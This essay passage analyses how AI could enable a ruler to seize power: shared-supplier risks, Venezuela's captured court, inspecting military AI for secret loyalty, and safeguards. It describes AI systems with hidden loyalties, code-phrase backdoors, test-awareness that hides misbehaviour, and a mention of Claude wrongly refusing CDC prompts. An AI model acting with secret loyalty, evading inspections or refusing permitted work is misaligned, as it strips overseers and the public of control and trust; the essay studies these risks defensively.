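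There is also some reason to expect the losses to spread slowly. *Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can convert one kind into another, but usually with difficulty. For instance, a powerful FBI official would struggle to become very rich or famous.

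### A calculation with five checks

Suppose a seizure faces five checks, any one of which can stop it: the supreme court, the legislature, the army, the civil service and the unions. Each stops it with probability q, independently of the others, so the seizure succeeds with probability (1 − q)⁵.

| Chance that each check stops the seizure | Chance that the seizure succeeds | Increase from the row above |
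|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | |
| 40% | 8% | 5 points |
| 30% | 17% | 9 points |
| 20% | 33% | 16 points |
| 10% | 59% | 26 points |

The checks weaken by the same amount from each row to the next, but the last step helps the ruler more than five times as much as the first.

An attempt is worthwhile for him once its chance of success exceeds L / (G + L), where G is what he would gain by succeeding and L is what he would lose by failing. If G and L are equal, that threshold is 50 per cent, and he reaches it when each check's chance of stopping him has fallen to about 13 per cent.

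If every check starts with a 50 per cent chance of stopping a seizure and loses four percentage points a year, a seizure would have a 47 per cent chance of success after nine years, and the ruler would still hold back. After ten years it would have a 59 per cent chance, and he would try. His behaviour changes abruptly even though the checks decline at a constant rate. He would still fail about two times in five, so a seizure becomes tempting before he becomes impossible to remove.

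A ruler with less to lose would act sooner. If he would lose only a quarter as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding, a 20 per cent chance of success is enough, and he would try after six years. A leader who expects to go to prison as soon as he leaves office might be in this position. A ruler who stood to lose four times what he could gain would wait until each check had less than a 5 per cent chance of stopping him.

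One strong check is enough to make a seizure unlikely to succeed. If it keeps a 90 per cent chance of stopping the seizure, the ruler has at most a 10 per cent chance of success, even if the other four checks are useless.

### When the checks share a supplier

These results depend heavily on the checks being independent. If all five always held or failed together, a seizure would succeed half the time instead of 3 per cent of the time, even if each check still had a 50 per cent chance of stopping it.

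Dependence on a single AI supplier could make all five checks vulnerable at once. Judges might use its systems to summarise evidence, officers to assess threats, legislators to analyse bills, civil servants to process cases and unions to organise their members. Suppose that each check has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a seizure while the systems work properly, and a 10 per cent chance if the ruler secretly controls them. Gaining control of the supplier would immediately raise his chance of success from 3 to 59 per cent. If that control disabled all five checks, he would be certain to succeed.

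Gradual adoption created this sharp threshold. Five institutions each made a sensible purchase from the same company, and none became noticeably weaker until someone took over that company.

The Forethought report on coups describes how this might work in an army. Several companies offer AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. A few officers hack it and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Plotters used to need a radio station to spread that message. Autonomous weapons could have a similar weakness if one company's AI systems designed most of them and reused the same software, because a few flaws might then let an attacker hack the majority.

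Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls AI infrastructure on which governments and critical systems depend could use that position to dictate terms. A supplier could do this without deceiving anyone, by openly threatening to withdraw the service. The threat would give the institutions some warning, but that would hardly help them if they had lost the ability to work without the service.

Using several suppliers restores some of the checks' independence. Suppose three of the five checks use company A and two use company B. A ruler who controlled A, and could disable every check that relied on it, would still face two working checks and succeed 25 per cent of the time. If he controlled only B, he would face three and succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. The Forethought report recommends that armed forces develop their AI with several independent companies, and the LessWrong post suggests using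 models with different allegiances that could watch one another.

However, models from two different companies may not be independent, because both companies might run them in the same data centres or build them on the same open-weight model. A large lead in capability would also undermine the policy. Hadshar points out that if one company is far ahead, its own systems may be the only ones good enough to inspect its products.

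People can also rely on an AI adviser without obeying it. A judge can read the evidence herself, and a colonel can call another colonel. Hadshar expects the volume and speed of information to leave people little choice but to rely on AI. That is plausible for routine work but less so for a constitutional crisis, when people have strong reasons to check what they are told. Controlling a supplier would probably help most in the first few hours of a seizure, before people had time to check.

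### Venezuela from 2004 to 2017

Venezuela shows how capturing a check on power in one decade can make a seizure easier in the next, even without AI. In 2002 the supreme court declined to try officers accused of taking part in a coup attempt against President Hugo Chávez. In 2004 his allies in the National Assembly enlarged the court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters.

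The court became most useful to the government after Chávez's death. In December 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the Assembly, enough to threaten his successor, Nicolás Maduro. The outgoing Assembly hurriedly appointed 13 more judges. The court then suspended the election of several legislators, which deprived the opposition of its two-thirds majority. When the Assembly seated the affected opposition members anyway, the court held it in contempt and declared its acts void.

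In late March 2017, in a case about oil ventures, the court ruled that while the contempt lasted it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself or give them to a body of its choice. Because the court was loyal to him, Maduro could shut the legislature down with a judgment and present it as ordinary law, when he would otherwise probably have needed soldiers. The court had changed from a check on the president into his means of removing another check, and the calculation with five separate checks doesn't account for that change.

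Resistance partly worked. The attorney general, Luisa Ortega, until then a government loyalist, said publicly that the ruling had broken the constitutional order. Foreign governments also condemned it, and within days the court withdrew the passages that took over the Assembly's powers. But the court still held the Assembly in contempt, so although the legislators had formally regained their powers, they could not pass a law that the government would recognise.

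Protests continued for about four months, and more than a hundred people died. Maduro meanwhile called an election for a constituent assembly, officially to write a new constitution. The opposition boycotted the vote in July, and the company that supplied the voting machines said the government had overstated turnout by at least a million votes. In August the new assembly dismissed Ortega and gave itself the power to pass laws, which gave Maduro the control over legislation that he had earlier failed to keep.

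He could try again because the first failure had done him so little harm. A seizure with a 17 per cent chance of success looks unpromising, but a ruler who could attempt it four times, with the same chance each time, would have about a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Maduro survived partly because of the judges, but also because the army stood by him, and he had given officers control of food supplies and other profitable business. We cannot tell from this case how much the events of 2004 contributed, or how often captured courts lead to seizures elsewhere. But it suggests that leaders can weaken a check without planning the seizure that follows. In 2004 Chávez was dealing with his opponents at the time, and he died in 2013, four years before the ruling.

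The opposition could not reverse the result on its own. In 2019 the Assembly's leader, Juan Guaidó, declared himself interim president and won recognition from dozens of countries, but most of the army ignored him. In 2024 the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner of the presidential election. The opposition published tally sheets showing that its candidate had won easily, but the supreme court upheld the declaration.

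In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro in Caracas and took him to the United States. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and his government stayed largely in place. Under an August agreement, Venezuela is to replace all of its supreme court judges and change the law governing the court, according to El Universal's *Venezuela acuerda renovar a todos los magistrados del Tribunal Supremo* (2026). La República's *Parlamento venezolano amplia comité para escoger magistrados del Tribunal Supremo* (2026) reports that the government and part of the opposition have also begun American-backed talks on reforming the political system.

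Chávez's allies packed the court within a year, but 22 years later Venezuelans were still waiting for a new one. Parliament formally set up the committee to propose new judges only in late October (Europa Press, *El Parlamento venezolano conforma el comité*, 2026). On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but gave no date (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026), and she ruled out holding them soon (Semana, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela*, 2026).

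### Why a ruler might wait

A ruler who expects to gain a decisive capability in a few years, such as an automated army, has less reason to gamble on a seizure now and good reason to keep each step small and legal in the meantime.

Suppose a leader who tried to seize power today would have a 59 per cent chance of success, and that he values success at +1 and failure at −1. Trying now is worth 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 on average. In two years, automated forces would raise his chance to 95 per cent, making an attempt worth 0.90. If he values losing office before then at 0, he should wait as long as he has more than a 20 per cent chance of still being in power when the forces arrive. If losing office would be as bad for him as a failed seizure, he should wait only if that chance is above 62 per cent.

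A ruler in this position might choose to leave the courts alone, because attacking them could make him lose the next election or start a fight before he was ready. In Luo's model, opponents who expect a ruler's power to grow have a reason to fight early. He would put his effort into buying the machines and making sure they obeyed him, and each step could look like ordinary defence policy.

The Forethought report suggests that some leaders might think of seizing power only when they have a clear opportunity. A president could buy automated forces really intending to deter a foreign enemy, then discover some years later, during a scandal, that nobody could stop her from using them at home.

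### How erosion can hinder a seizure or make it unnecessary

Weakening a check can backfire if people notice. In the earlier example, five independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of stopping a seizure. If the ruler quietly disables one, his chance of success doubles, from 3.1 to 6.3 per cent. But if the attack alarms the other four, so that each has a 60 per cent chance of stopping him, his chance falls to 2.6 per cent. He is worse off whenever the attack raises each remaining check's chance of stopping him above about 58 per cent.

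Visible erosion can provoke resistance, as it did in Venezuela, where the ruling of March 2017 turned the attorney general against the government and brought huge crowds onto the streets. Divided opponents may also find it easier to unite against an obvious abuse than against a series of technical changes, many of which seem too small to fight over. Erosion therefore helps a later seizure most when it is hard to notice, or when the people it alarms have already lost the means to act.

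A ruler may also gain so much through erosion that he doesn't need to seize power. 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which the executives of two AI companies could take over the American government's AI council by force "but they don't need to", because their systems already steer every major decision. In her interview, Hadshar described a similar country where elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and the candidates compete mainly over how much money to hand out. A small group decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. If nobody else could change this arrangement, the group would be entrenched without having broken the law.

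Such a ruler also has more to lose. Suppose complete control counts as 100 and the ruler would lose everything he has if a seizure failed. If he already holds 70, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if he holds 40. Erosion makes a seizure more likely to succeed but leaves the ruler with less to gain from one.

This may help explain the timing in Venezuela. Maduro moved against the legislature only after his party had lost control of it in an election, when he had much less power to lose but still controlled the court. On the same scale, a ruler who holds 70 and has a 59 per cent chance of success would not attempt a seizure. If an election reduced his holding to 40, he would have reason to attempt one, even though the checks on him were no weaker than before.

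## What can be detected under each picture

A seizure can therefore become more likely while every check on the ruler looks the same as before. How much an observer could learn in time depends on how entrenchment happens. If it comes through a single capability, only a few facts matter, but somebody may be hiding them. Most of the evidence is public when entrenchment comes through many small losses, though people can argue for years about what that evidence shows.

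### A few facts that somebody may be hiding

Whether a president could seize power with automated forces depends on whose orders the machines accept, whether they would refuse an unlawful order, and who else could cancel it. An inspector would look for this in access lists, software settings and training records. Armies have good reason to keep these secret, since an enemy who knew which officers could command the drones would know whose credentials to steal.

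Watching the drones at work would not help much to detect secret loyalty, because a drone that obeys the law and one that obeys only the president behave identically as long as the president gives lawful orders. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an army's drones are secretly loyal to the president. If they carry out his lawful orders faultlessly for ten years, she should still think the chance is 10 per cent, because both kinds of drone would have done so. If the drones are loyal to him, he can seize power from the day they arrive, and the seizure may be the first visible sign of that capability.

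Factories and data centres are harder to hide. Researchers can estimate who owns the most computing power and therefore who could train the strongest model, but this estimate doesn't show who has trained it or what it is for. A company can also use a model internally for months before it sells access. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, as Cotra fears, a lot could happen in those months.

Disclosure laws reveal only some of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they make a new model available to outsiders, but not for a model that stays inside the company. The largest developers must also publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services,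 normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so competitors, journalists and voters have no right to see them.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what matters for political entrenchment. It covers mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from causes such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might never escape anyone's control. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

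The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither law requires a company to tell the public how far its internal models are ahead of the ones it sells, how many copies are running, or who can give them instructions. Employees may be the most likely source of such facts, and California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers.

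### Many signals that each have an explanation

The steps in a ratchet are usually public. For example, a court loses part of its budget, a newspaper changes owners, or a ministry buys software and stops recruiting. Each step has a plausible reason, and some of the reasons are true. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the resulting uncertainty divides the people trying to defend democracy, separates them from the wider public, and can discourage voters from turning out.

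Memory makes the problem worse. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline". Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so none of them noticed how much had disappeared over a century. Similarly, an official who joined a tax office after it automated its audits will see the absence of human auditors as normal.

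Written records help, but a slow decline can also stay below researchers' thresholds for years. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. It treats a change of less than 0.05 as noise and counts a country as "autocratizing" only when its score has fallen by at least 0.1. A country that lost 0.01 a year would take five years to reach the first threshold and ten to reach the second.

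### The dispute over whether democracy is declining

Political scientists disagree about whether even the worldwide decline in these ratings reflects a real decline in democracy. V-Dem typically asks five or more experts to judge matters such as censorship in each country. Little and Meng (*Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, 2024) looked instead at facts that require little judgement, and found hardly any decline over the previous decade.

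Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They seriously tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. Governments had jailed more journalists since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. An index combining the main electoral and constitutional indicators was close to its record high in 2020, while the average ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House had fallen modestly.

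Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such counts miss, or experts may have become harsher as they read more about backsliding. V-Dem corrects for experts who are consistently harsh or lenient, but it assumes their standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least part of the gap.

Freedom House replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the gap comes from the range of indicators each side uses. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found, in a separate survey of experts on American democracy, that those who had worked for V-Dem or who spoke out about the subject on Twitter were no more pessimistic than the rest. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues rebuilt democracy scores from observable facts in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* and reported some backsliding. Little and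 Meng answered in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that this decline was well within the margin of error. They added that none of their critics had disputed the flat electoral figures, and asked why leaders who had weakened people's rights were not staying in power longer.

In past declines, courts and legislatures have tended to lose their ability to constrain the government first, and elections have deteriorated last. If a gradual ratchet followed the same pattern, the rate at which rulers lose elections would stay flat for at least the first several years, as it would if there were no decline, so it could not be used to distinguish the two until later.

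V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) later tested the charge of bias directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 of the project's experts, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. They asked a randomly chosen half about the world before asking about the expert's own country, and the other half afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), experts asked about the world first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Oddly, being asked about the world first did make experts rate the trend in their country's restaurants lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71.

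In the experts' actual V-Dem ratings, too, views about their own country mattered more than views about the world. This makes a large bias less likely, but the experiment could not fully test Little and Meng's idea because they suspect a change that affected nearly all experts over several years. Reminding people of a belief they already hold may not reveal any effect it had on their standards when they first formed it.

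By 2026, V-Dem's own researchers disagreed about part of this question. Nord and colleagues report that 44 countries are autocratizing and that democracy for the average person in the world is back at its 1978 level. In a commentary in the same report, four of the project's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. They stand by the data but object to weighting countries by population, because India and the United States then drive the trend. They note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score in 2025, and that election quality has held steady, on average, where countries still hold elections. This is close to what Little and Meng found.

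The unweighted world average fell by only 0.002 in 2025, but changes too small to detect in a single year can add up to one that matters. The average fell from 0.41 in 2012 to 0.37 in 2025, and Nord and colleagues find that the cumulative decline has been statistically significant since 2020.

The United States was the main exception. Its liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, and V-Dem finds a larger one-year drop in only 36 of 25,464 country-years since 1789. Its election ratings did not change, because experts reassess those only in election years. After such a fall, a ruling party could still lose a fair election, so an observer who followed only the ratings or only the election results would have a poor idea of the country's condition.

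### How democratic a country is and how easily it could recover

Ratings and counts both measure how democratic a country is now. Entrenchment depends on how hard the damage would be to reverse, which can differ greatly between two countries with the same score. For example, a new president could quickly cancel decrees that a predecessor used to bypass parliament, but young judges appointed to fill the courts could serve for thirty years.

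The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Little and Meng note that dictatorships with parties and legislatures look more democratic than one-man rule and would score higher on most indices, yet they are the most durable kind of dictatorship. A dictator who sets up a parliament may raise his country's score while making himself harder to remove.

Past recoveries give a rough idea of the odds of reversing a democratic decline. According to Nord and colleagues, countries have reversed about 70 per cent of the declines in the current worldwide wave, most often around the end of the first electoral cycle. But that rate comes from governments that needed human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. V-Dem's liberal democracy index covers elections, civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the executive by the courts and legislature. A government could automate most of its tax collection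 and policing without changing any of these, so its score might stay level while the chance of recovery fell.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Some researchers try to measure how well a system recovers without waiting for a disaster. Critical slowing down is the idea that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, just as a ball nudged from the bottom of a bowl takes longer to settle if the bowl becomes shallower. Ecologists look for this slowing in records of animal and plant populations, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) describe in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*.

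In politics, x(t) might be the distance between a country's score for judicial independence in year t and its usual level. A simple model is:

x(t+1) = αx(t) + noise

Here α is the share of this year's deviation that remains next year, and the noise is a new random disturbance each year with variance σ². If the variance of x has settled at a value V, then α²V carries over each year and the noise adds σ². So V = α²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − α²).

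| α | Share of a disturbance left after five years | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33σ² |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96σ² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50σ² |

As α approaches 1, the score moves further from its usual level and takes longer to return, even if the disturbances don't grow. An observer who saw this might be able to warn of a ratchet while the average score still looked normal.

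Political records are too short to detect a rise in α reliably. The standard error of an estimate of α from n observations is about √((1 − α²)/n). With 20 yearly observations and a true α of 0.7, that is 0.16, so the estimate could easily come out at 0.4 or at 1. Short records also bias the estimate downward, here by roughly 0.15. To distinguish a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 with reasonable confidence, an observer would need about 125 years of data before the change and 125 after it. Monthly data over the same 20 years would cut the standard error only to about 0.13, because a short record contains few complete recoveries, however often measurements are taken. Ratings that carry over from one election to the next also make recovery look slower than it is.

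The method also fails when the change is a sudden jump. A hard enough kick will knock the ball out of a deep bowl, and α gives no warning because the bowl has not changed. The delivery of an automated army could be such a kick. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, found that countries often change little for long periods and occasionally change a lot in one year, as Germany did in 1933 and Chile in 1973. They did not test for warning signs, but they reproduced the overall pattern of movement in 108 countries from 1990 to 2020 with a model that draws waiting times and jumps at random. In such a model, nothing slows down before a jump.

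Gradual change does not always produce slowing, either. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which the bowl becomes narrower and steeper before a shift, so that variance falls and recovery gets faster. An observer of entrenchment must also decide whose recovery to measure. As a ruler becomes entrenched, courts may take longer to recover from his attacks, but he may recover faster from protests, which would make the country look increasingly calm.

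A few studies have tried to apply these ideas to politics. *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion* (Chung, Chew and Lai, 2016) reports critical slowing down before a shift in a US party's popularity between 1980 and 2012. It also reports that the party did not regain its popularity when it became as attractive as before, which resembles a ratchet. However, the period contains only nine presidential elections, and the paper studies a party losing popularity rather than a country losing its democracy.

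*Early-Warning Signals of Democratic Collapse* (2026) combines economic trouble, polarization, Nazi mobilization and other pressures in Germany from 1928 to 1934 into an index of stress. In its simulations, stress builds slowly and then power concentrates quickly. But the simulations used nonlinear response functions, so a sharp transition is not very surprising. The index also covers only a democracy that collapsed. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings have shown that researchers who examine only systems that collapsed can find apparent warning signs even when the collapse was pure chance. A fair test would include democracies that survived similar stress.

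Other work is further from practical use. In the simulations in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026), opinions fragment well before a new one becomes dominant. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) measures how fast countries change and proposes its method as a framework for assessing risk. None of these works predicted a change of regime before it happened. *Stability of democracies* (Wiesner, Birdi and colleagues, 2018) points to a more basic problem with the bowl analogy, which is that the parts of a society can adapt under stress. People who notice that a regime is becoming less stable may act to restore its stability.

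### Creating the situation instead of waiting for it

An agency's fallback capacity is easier to measure than a country's distance from a tipping point. It can be tested by switching off the agency's AI systems and seeing how much of the work still gets done. Unplanned outages sometimes provide the same test. In May 2021, a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and the service took about four months to restore its systems fully.

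A short planned test with the AI switched off mostly checks the emergency plan. A long one also measures how much staff can do without AI, but it harms the people they serve. Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a day with AI, and its staff could decide 3,000 without it. A one-day test leaves 7,000 claims waiting. If the systems can handle 11,000 a day when they come back on, the agency clears the backlog within a week and hardly anybody notices. A 30-day test leaves 210,000 claims waiting and many families without money.

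A cheaper method is to have officials decide a random 5 per cent of claims without AI all year. That would show whether they can still do the work and how long it takes, though not whether the phone lines and paper records could handle the full load. It would also keep some officials in practice.

Repeated tests of how much essential work an agency can do without AI would measure the ratchet more directly than any democracy index. A fall from 60 per cent to 40 per cent over three years, for example, would show growing dependence without relying on ratings that might reflect experts' moods. Ministers could still cheat by borrowing retired staff or choosing a quiet month, so an independent auditor would have to set the date and give little notice.

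Testing whether armed forces would refuse an unlawful order is more delicate. An officer who gives soldiers a fake order to storm parliament might start a real crisis, and would also teach them that such orders can be exercises, which a later plotter could exploit. AI systems are easier to test because engineers can give a copy thousands of simulated orders.

If a system refuses all of 300 independent unlawful orders, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that it would obey fewer than 1 per cent of orders like them. This result doesn't cover other kinds of orders. For example, a system that obeys one person's secret code phrase would pass every test that left the phrase out. A system might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over, or the next software update might change its behaviour. The inspector therefore needs to test the version in service, over its normal communication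 channels with the weapons disabled, and retest it after each update.

The inspector should also test who commands the machines. As an exercise, a court could order that authority over some of them be transferred, and she could check whether they still responded to their old commander. Even a system that refuses all of his unlawful orders could be dangerous if nobody else can give it lawful orders.

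She can learn something from even an imperfect test that she cannot learn from years of normal service. If the test would expose half of all secretly loyal systems and the drones pass, she should lower her estimate that they are loyal to the president from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. The president may also forbid the test. If an honest government would forbid it 50 per cent of the time, for reasons of military secrecy, and a plotting government would forbid it 90 per cent of the time, his refusal should raise her estimate from 10 per cent to only about 17 per cent.

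## When intervention is still possible

An inspector who thinks there is a 17 per cent chance that an army's drones are secretly loyal to the president has to decide whether to act or wait for better evidence. She can wait if opponents could still repair the damage later, even if it would be harder, but not if the president will soon be able to permanently stop them from doing so.

### A deadline and a rising price

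Suppose that automated forces loyal to one person will be ready in year 6, and that his opponents need two years to pass and carry out a law dividing command of those forces. They have to start by year 4. Starting in year 1 takes no less effort than starting in year 4, but starting in year 5 is useless because the forces will be ready when the work is half done.

In practice nobody knows when the forces will be ready. If they are equally likely to be ready at any time between year 4 and year 8, opponents who start in year 4 have only an even chance of finishing first. For a 90 per cent chance, they must start by about year 2.4. The ruler may also speed up the forces' deployment once he sees the law coming, for example by declaring an emergency and skipping the usual tests.

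A response can take longer than expected. In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to replace the AI models of one supplier, Anthropic, and could turn to several other companies. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the transition. The department stopped using Anthropic's products only in early October, later than it had planned, according to the South Korean news site iNews24, which cites the BBC. That was seven months after President Trump's order. A legislature trying to restrain an unwilling president would probably need much longer.

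Under a ratchet, opponents can still act in year 5 or year 10, but restoring lost checks takes more effort the longer they wait. If the effort required rises by 20 per cent a year, it doubles in about four years and reaches about 6.2 times the original level (1.2¹⁰) after ten. The tenth year of delay alone adds about as much effort as the whole task would have taken at the start, compared with a fifth of that amount for the first year.

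Eventually, intervening takes more resources than opponents have. Opponents who started with ten times the resources needed would no longer have enough after about 12.6 years. If they also lost a tenth of their resources every year, as unions shrank and newspapers closed, this would happen after eight years.

When a jump is coming and checks are also eroding, the erosion makes the last useful starting date earlier. A government that has lost its experienced officials takes longer to do anything, including dividing command of an army. Suppose the two-year response takes 20 per cent longer for every year that opponents delay. Opponents who start in year t then finish in year t + 2 × 1.2ᵗ, so they finish before year 6 only if they start by about year 2.7.

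| Year action starts | Jump in year 6 | Price rising 20% a year, no jump | Jump in year 6, response slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In time | 1.0 | In time |
| 2 | In time | 1.4 | In time |
| 3 | In time | 1.7 | Too late |
| 4 | Just in time | 2.1 | Too late |
| 5 | Too late | 2.5 | Too late |
| 10 | Too late | 6.2 | Too late |

Opponents who did not notice that their response was slowing would start in year 3 believing they had a year to spare.

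### Two ways to wait too long

People who wait for a clear violation, such as troops entering parliament, may let years of smaller losses pass. Others may notice the losses but trust courts and elections to reverse them later, as they often have, even when automated forces are about to make that impossible.

These mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose acting now means a loss of 1 unit, and waiting six years raises the loss to 3 if the danger is gradual. If there is a jump, the loss is 100, because opponents would lose everything they wanted to protect. Waiting for a clear line when the danger is gradual then adds 2 units of loss, while trusting later correction when a jump is coming adds 99. On these numbers, the jump is the greater worry unless gradual entrenchment is about 50 times as likely.

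There may also be no danger, in which case acting now wastes 1 unit. Someone who puts the chance of gradual loss at 20 per cent should act now if they put the chance of a jump above 0.4 per cent. Someone who thinks a jump is impossible should act now only if they put the chance of gradual loss above one in three.

Waiting too long for a ruler to cross a clear line can be just as harmful. He may never cross one, since a ruler who already gets his way has little reason to send troops into parliament. In the earlier example, opponents with shrinking resources no longer had enough to act after eight years, so if they ignored a gradual loss for ten years, they would lose 100 too. Because the two losses are equal over that period, the worse mistake is to ignore the more likely danger.

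The case for acting early also depends on the safeguard doing little harm. If losing a major war would also do 100 units of harm, a safeguard that made defeat one percentage point more likely would add 1 unit to the expected harm of acting now. The person who puts gradual loss at 20 per cent should then act only if the chance of a jump is above 1.4 per cent.

### Safeguards against a jump

Forethought's report on coups argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help a plotter. It recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

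One way to share command is to require two people to approve any use of automated forces inside the country. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order, the chance that both approve it is 1 per cent. But if each is reachable within minutes 95 per cent of the time, both are reachable only 90 per cent of the time, which could be dangerous during an attack. Letting any two of three people approve an order raises the chance of reaching enough of them to 99 per cent, but it also raises the chance of an unlawful approval to 2.8 per cent. The president must not choose more than one of the three, because two of his allies could approve an unlawful order together. Operations abroad could keep their existing chain of command, which would limit the harm to national defence.

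AI may make it easier to add approvers by saving labour elsewhere. Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, whose Maven system the Pentagon uses. He said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an interest in praising the system, but if he is right, about 4,000 hours of work have become four. Three more people could each spend four hours reviewing the plan, and the total would still be less than half a per cent of the original hours. Without these reviewers, one person does work in which 50 people once had a chance to object.

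Machines that refuse unlawful orders could stop a president who had won over all the approvers, but they would also refuse some lawful orders. Suppose one order in 100,000 is unlawful and a system wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000. The system would refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one, and commanders would soon demand a way to override it.

Mistaken refusals already happen in ordinary government work. In 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A short list of forbidden acts, such as using force against parliament, the courts or polling stations, would probably cause fewer mistakes than a general instruction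 to judge whether orders are lawful, though a plotter could still look for an act the list left out.

Buying from several suppliers prevents anyone from disabling every check by taking over one company, and it is easier to justify on military grounds. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called relying on a single model a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. But the extra suppliers have to be ready in advance, because vetting is slow. Anthropic's clearance for classified work took 18 months, which would use up most of a two-year response.

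### Safeguards against gradual loss

Judges and legislators often let a small step pass because it does less harm than a fight would do to them. They can partly avoid this by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a response. For example, a law might require a tax office to resume hiring once its staff can do less than half of its essential work without AI. Nobody would then have to decide whether a fall from 51 to 49 per cent was serious enough to oppose.

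A government could still stop at 51 per cent and do its damage elsewhere. Triggers are safer if an independent auditor takes the measurements and the consequence does not need the government's cooperation. For example, the office might automatically lose its authority to sign new AI contracts until it hired enough people.

If a power has an expiry date, the ruler must win approval to keep it. Opponents of a permanent power need a majority to repeal it, and often enough votes to override a veto. If the power lapses after two years, they only have to block its renewal, which a single chamber of the legislature can often do. Legislatures have long used expiry dates to control armies. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and the British Parliament has regularly renewed the law governing its army since 1689.

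Renewal can become routine, however. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 16 of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 permanent.

A legislature also cannot let an AI system lapse if pensions would stop the next day, so expiry dates work only if enough staff can take over. Suppose an agency spends 500 million a year on staff and could buy AI to do the same work for 50 million. Keeping a fifth of the staff would cost 100 million a year and reduce the annual saving from 450 million to 350 million. People whose cases were handled by staff would also wait longer than those whose cases were handled by AI.

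A finance minister looking for cuts may see these officials as an expensive duplication of the system's work. Their jobs would be easier to defend if they also checked the system's decisions, because the agency would then benefit from them every year, even if it never had to switch the system off.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier can also act as a check by refusing to sell. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

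On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

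Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

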